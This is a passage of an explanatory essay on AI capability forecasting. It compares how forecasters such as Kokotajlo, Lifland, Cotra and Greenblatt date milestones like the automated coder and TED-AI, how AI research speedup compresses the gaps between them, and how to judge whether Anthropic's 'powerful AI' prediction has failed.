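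Chan and colleagues recommend that companies run randomized trials comparing people with AI, but acknowledge that these take much more effort than ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic's staff surveys and OpenAI's task success rates are easier to collect, but neither involves a person doing the same work as the AI.

Anthropic's replay method might be a practical compromise, since it uses decisions that researchers have already made. A lab could pick researchers at random, then pick random moments from their sessions instead of choosing moments when they took a detour. Human judges would compare each researcher's next step with the model's without knowing which was which. The model's percentile would be the share of researchers it beat more often than not. The main weakness is that the judges could see how the researcher's choice turned out but would have to guess how the model's would have turned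 out. A lab could check some of those guesses by running the experiments the model proposed.

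## How much does the choice of human move the forecast date?

Forecasters who date several milestones usually put them between a few months and about four years apart. The gaps depend partly on how much better one reference human is than another, and on how much AI is already speeding up research when it matches the weaker one.

### One forecaster, two milestones

Dates from different forecasters are hard to compare because forecasters disagree about much more than which human to use, and they answer slightly different questions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's dates allow for ordinary regulation, but mostly not for an aggressive effort to slow AI down. Comparing one person's dates for two milestones is cleaner.

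Lifland has used the same model to forecast both the Automated Coder (AC) and the superhuman coder (SC). In December 2025, AI Futures forecast AC for late 2030 and SC for December 2031. The SC date is only about a year later, even though an SC has to match a hypothetical staff far more productive than the actual coders an AC has to match.

Even the one-year figure is rough, because the two dates were calculated differently. For the AC date, Lifland ran the model many times with different parameter values and took the median, late 2030. The SC date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) warns that the two methods sometimes give significantly different answers.

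For example, a reader of the AI Futures Project newsletter noticed that the web pages for Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast gave two sets of dates. One set appears to come from a single run, in which AC arrived in November 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) seven months later, in June 2028. The other set gives the medians of the distribution, October 2027 for AC and November 2028 for SAR, which are 13 months apart.

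Cotra's dates cover a wider range. Early in 2026, in Planned Obsolescence, she expected AI research to reach adequacy, where AIs can make some progress without people, within a couple of years. She expected parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy, where AIs do better without people than with them, within another year. The forecast for AI doing AI research without people could therefore be two years or five, depending on the milestone. Cotra says that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median by changing the definition.

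AC and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) are further apart in what they demand, since AC only requires replacing a coding staff, while TED-AI requires matching top experts at virtually all cognitive work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported median forecasts for AC of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland). They also brought their TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. The gap between the two milestones is therefore about one year for Kokotajlo and three for Lifland.

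Greenblatt left more time between AC and TED-AI than either Kokotajlo or Lifland did. In a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' update, Greenblatt reported being close to Lifland on both milestones, but earlier on AC and later on TED-AI. Greenblatt's medians for the two must be at least three years apart, and probably about four.

| Forecaster | Less demanding milestone | More demanding milestone | Gap between dates |
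|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's model, December 2025 | AC: late 2030 | SC: December 2031 | About 1 year |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Adequacy: about 2028 | Supremacy: about the start of 2031 | About 3 years |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | TED-AI: about mid-2029 | About 1 year |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AC: mid-2030 | TED-AI: about mid-2033 | About 3 years |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Parity in AI research: early 2031 | TED-AI: about mid-2034 | About 3.5 years |
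| Kokotajlo, August 2026, uplift method | AC: October 2027 | SAR: November 2028 | 13 months |

A milestone that sounds harder can have an earlier forecast date. The same newsletter reader asked why Kokotajlo's August median for SAR was December 2028, a month later than his median for TED-AI. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything should also be a superhuman AI researcher. The working definition of TED-AI, automating 95% of remote jobs, may explain this because it does not strictly require matching the best AI researcher. Greenblatt has also worried that this definition is weaker than AI Futures intended.

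### Why the gaps between medians are too long

The difference between two medians usually overstates how long a forecaster expects to wait between the milestones, as Greenblatt points out in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026). Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but the median for the time between the two milestones is only about 1.75 years, assuming parity happens before 2035.

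The median time to reach a later milestone can be longer than the sum of the median times for each stage, because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time and a delay at any stage can make the milestone late. Suppose AI will reach one milestone in 2, 4 or 8 years, and will then need another 1, 2 or 5 years to reach the next, with all nine combinations equally likely. The median for the first milestone is 4 years and the median wait after it is 2 years, but the median for the second milestone is 7 years, not 6.

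Greenblatt also expects a shorter wait for TED-AI if AI reaches parity in mid-2028 than if it reaches parity later. A government that relied on Lifland's April dates for three years' notice between AC and TED-AI would probably get less, especially if AC came early.

### Dividing human work by the speedup

The *AI 2027* forecasts show why milestones defined by very different reference humans can have similar dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long a company's human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or extra compute. They then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work, which shortened the gap between the dates.

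They estimated that getting from an SC to a SAR, or from the best coder to the best researcher, would take four human-only years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. They also gave a 15% chance that the gap would be zero. They expected about two years if training the missing skills took no more compute than training the SC, and about five if it took much more or the obstacle was scientific. Since they thought an SC would make software progress five times faster, the four years of work would take 0.8 years, or about ten months.

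Their simulation gave only 0.3 years, because the speedup rises from 5 to 25 as the AI gets closer to being a SAR. If the speedup grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the calendar time is

T = H × (1 − a/b) / (a × ln(b/a))

where H is the human-only time, a is the speedup at the start and b is the speedup at the end. With four years and speedups of 5 and 25, this gives 0.4 years. Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about 0.34, close to the published figure. The formula also reproduces their results for the later milestones, superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI):

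| Step | Human-only years | Speedup, start to end | Calendar years if the speedup stayed at its starting value | Calendar years in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The last step requires about 24 times as much human work as the first but takes about half as long. If these speedups are right, the choice of superhuman standard matters little to a forecast, because all the dates fall within about a year of one another. FutureSearch's forecasters estimated longer gaps of 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR.

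The forecast dates for automating the median researcher and the best one are also close together. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the automated median researcher zero to three months before the SC, and so roughly four to seven months before the SAR. They also equate those three months with about three human-only years, which seems to be a mistake, since three months at five times the normal speed is only 1.25 years. If they did mean three human-only years, the gap between the automated median researcher and the SAR would still be less than a year.

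### When AI speeds research up only a little

Those short gaps depend on the large speedups. The four years of human work between the best coder and the best researcher would take 3.3 years if AI made progress 1.2 times as fast, two years at 2 times, ten months at 5 times and two months at 25 times. The choice of human therefore moves the forecast date most when AI speeds up research only modestly, which is when labs and governments most want a warning.

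The speedup may be modest when AI masters coding. In Redwood Research's analysis of Anthropic's forecast, Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. At that rate, the same four years of progress would take about 2.4 years. Growth in compute would shorten this somewhat, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only figure assumes a fixed supply of compute.

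Greenblatt also observed that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them. That gap lies near the bottom of the scale, where AI does not yet speed up its own improvement much. The forecast date for matching a competent engineer could therefore be more than a year before the date for matching the best engineer, even if the date for matching the best researcher is only months after that.

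AI Futures' change of model is further evidence that the speedup matters. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model put SC in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. AI Futures attributes about two of those five years to assuming that AI would speed up research less before SC arrived. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each account for about one year. The smaller assumed speedup also helped lengthen the median time from SC to ASI in the new model.

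Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about how quickly AI's research taste improves. In a comment at the AI Futures Project, Lifland said that putting his lower figure into Kokotajlo's settings would lengthen the time between AC and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years, without changing either definition.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple way to forecast AC from coding uplift. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed from AI, doubles at a constant rate. The time to a given bar is

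months = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift at AC.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a bar of 20. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would put AC in about May 2028. With a bar of 32, the figure from the group's full model, AC would take about 25 months, arriving in about September 2028, so raising the bar by 60% delays the milestone by less than four months.

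Disagreements about the present have a larger effect:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Bar for AC | Months until AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The last row uses Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift, which comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered that result biased downward. The average uplift in Anthropic's staff survey was 4 in April 2026, while its surveys had put uplift at 1.25 seven months earlier. That would mean the extra speed (uplift minus 1) was doubling every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong new model gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that the pace is slower.

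In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AC approaches, and AI's contribution speeds up the growth in capabilities. The model's uplift version therefore gave October 2027 for Kokotajlo, about seven months earlier than the simple extrapolation. Switching from the simple extrapolation to the full model moves the date more than raising the bar from 20 to 32.

Uplift may also be the wrong quantity to extrapolate. Another reader of the AI Futures Project newsletter argued that any multiplier times zero programmers is still zero, so evidence of AI working without coders should count for much more than evidence of AI speeding them up. The reply was that AIs will take on more and more of the work until they do all of it, so uplift is a valid proxy for how close they are. The reader doubted this, asking how a company without coders would get managers who know enough about code to direct the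 AIs.

The earlier example of a company with 100 coders supports the reader's point. If the extra speed there doubled every five months, uplift would rise from its level just past adequacy to its level at parity in about three weeks. Cotra expects the gap between adequacy and parity in AI research to last about two years. Even if the example exaggerates the problem, a forecaster can learn very little from an uplift trend about the dates of milestones that differ mainly in how well AIs manage alone.

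### Other assumptions that move the date

The AI Futures forecasts before August relied on time horizons, which are an uncertain guide to what a lab's best engineers can do. According to METR, changing only the parameter that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier moves AC from 2028 to 2049 in that version of the model. In the table of forecasters, changing the reference human never moves a date by as much as a quarter of that.

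Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed about what length of task AC requires. In April, Kokotajlo's median was one year of human work at an 80% success rate, and Lifland's was 125 years. Part of the disagreement is about how to count the time for a project that many people work on in parallel, which is a question about which humans the AI has to replace. In the AI Futures Project comment, Lifland calculated that replacing 1 year with 125 moves AC from October 2028 to December 2029. The shift is only 14 months because doublings in the model come faster at longer horizons. With purely exponential growth, the seven extra doublings would take about two and a half years at 4.5 months each.

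By August the group had three methods for dating AC, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, and they gave similar dates. Kokotajlo considered this a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs were independent, because each forecaster chose the parameters for all three methods. The group says it tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters, though Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing the uplift parameters.

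New evidence can also move a date by years while the reference human stays the same. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, the model forecast that AI would reach the median company researcher's taste in about May 2030. The median of the November 2026 runs fitted to METR's findings was September 2026, more than three and a half years earlier, though those runs aren't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's.

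### What forecasters expect after AI matches top researchers

The dates of these milestones matter mainly because of what might follow. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records of general prediction) how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various tasks by 2027.

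The survey defined the acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The definition therefore covers progress from bigger training runs as well as from better research.

Without any condition, the experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The survey then asked them to suppose particular results:

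- *AI beats people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day.* Neither group considered this very informative, since many of them already expected it by 2027.
- *AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.* The experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%.
- *A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers.* The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

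The experts barely changed their forecast if AI could do month-long projects better than researchers, but more than doubled it if AI could replace researchers. The researchers are similar in both cases, but the AI has to win a contest in the first and do the whole job in the second. The experts may also have already expected AI to win the contest, in which case a win would give them little new information.

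METR concluded that success on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. They would still disagree about its consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close.

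This was a small pilot, and METR treats the results as only suggestive. The experts weren't representative of the field, participants seem to have interpreted some definitions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. With only eight answers that far apart, the median can change a lot if one person revises theirs.

### When has a prediction failed?

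Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is difficult to score. Before estimating the forecast's probability in Redwood Research's 2025 analysis, Greenblatt had to decide what Anthropic was predicting, how confidently and by what deadline. Using a definition that turned the comparison with Nobel laureates into a list of work that AI could automate, Greenblatt gave the forecast a probability of about 6%.

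Anthropic's confidence varied between documents. In its blog post about its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote "we expect", but in the recommendations themselves it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei had written in his original essay that 2026 was possible but that it could take much longer. Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%. If that is what Anthropic meant, a miss would be only moderate evidence against its judgment, since a well-calibrated forecaster misses half of all such predictions. If Anthropic meant 25%, a miss would be even weaker evidence.

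The deadline was vague as well. Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but would charitably allow the first half. On that reading, the prediction would clearly have failed if AIs obviously couldn't do any of the work on Greenblatt's list at the start of July 2027. The outcome would be debatable if an AI could automate AI research but not the other jobs, or if a company had built such a system and kept it private, though in the second case Greenblatt expects that strong public evidence would appear soon afterward.

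The definition of "powerful AI" alone could shift the forecast date by a year or more. Suppose that by June 2026, AI were making research engineers about three times faster and usually completing multi-week tasks at AI companies. Greenblatt's median would then be around mid-2029 for full automation of AI research and the start of 2031 for powerful AI. Someone who took "powerful AI" to mean automating AI research could say it had arrived a year and a half before someone who required Nobel-level ability in the listed fields.

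To find out sooner whether Anthropic was on track, Greenblatt worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027, using a compressed version of the *AI 2027* scenario. In that timeline, AI makes research engineers about five times faster by September 2026, fully automates research engineering by December, and automates all AI research by February. Greenblatt expected a much smaller speedup, about 1.75x by the end of 2026.

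The evidence from late 2026 fits neither timeline well. If the estimates for Anthropic are right, an uplift of 10 to 12 would put the company ahead of the September checkpoint and far ahead of Greenblatt's forecast. But the limits METR found on what AI can do alone rule out meeting the December checkpoint. Supporters of Anthropic's forecast can cite the uplift and critics can cite the limited autonomy, because the phrase "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" doesn't specify which to measure.

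Amodei's earlier prediction about code had a similar problem. In 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, with some complications, but also thought the share of code written by AI was the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic's employees were reporting a speedup of only 20–40% when AI was already writing a large share of their code, probably more than half. AI could therefore have passed 90% on schedule while the company was still far from replacing its engineers.
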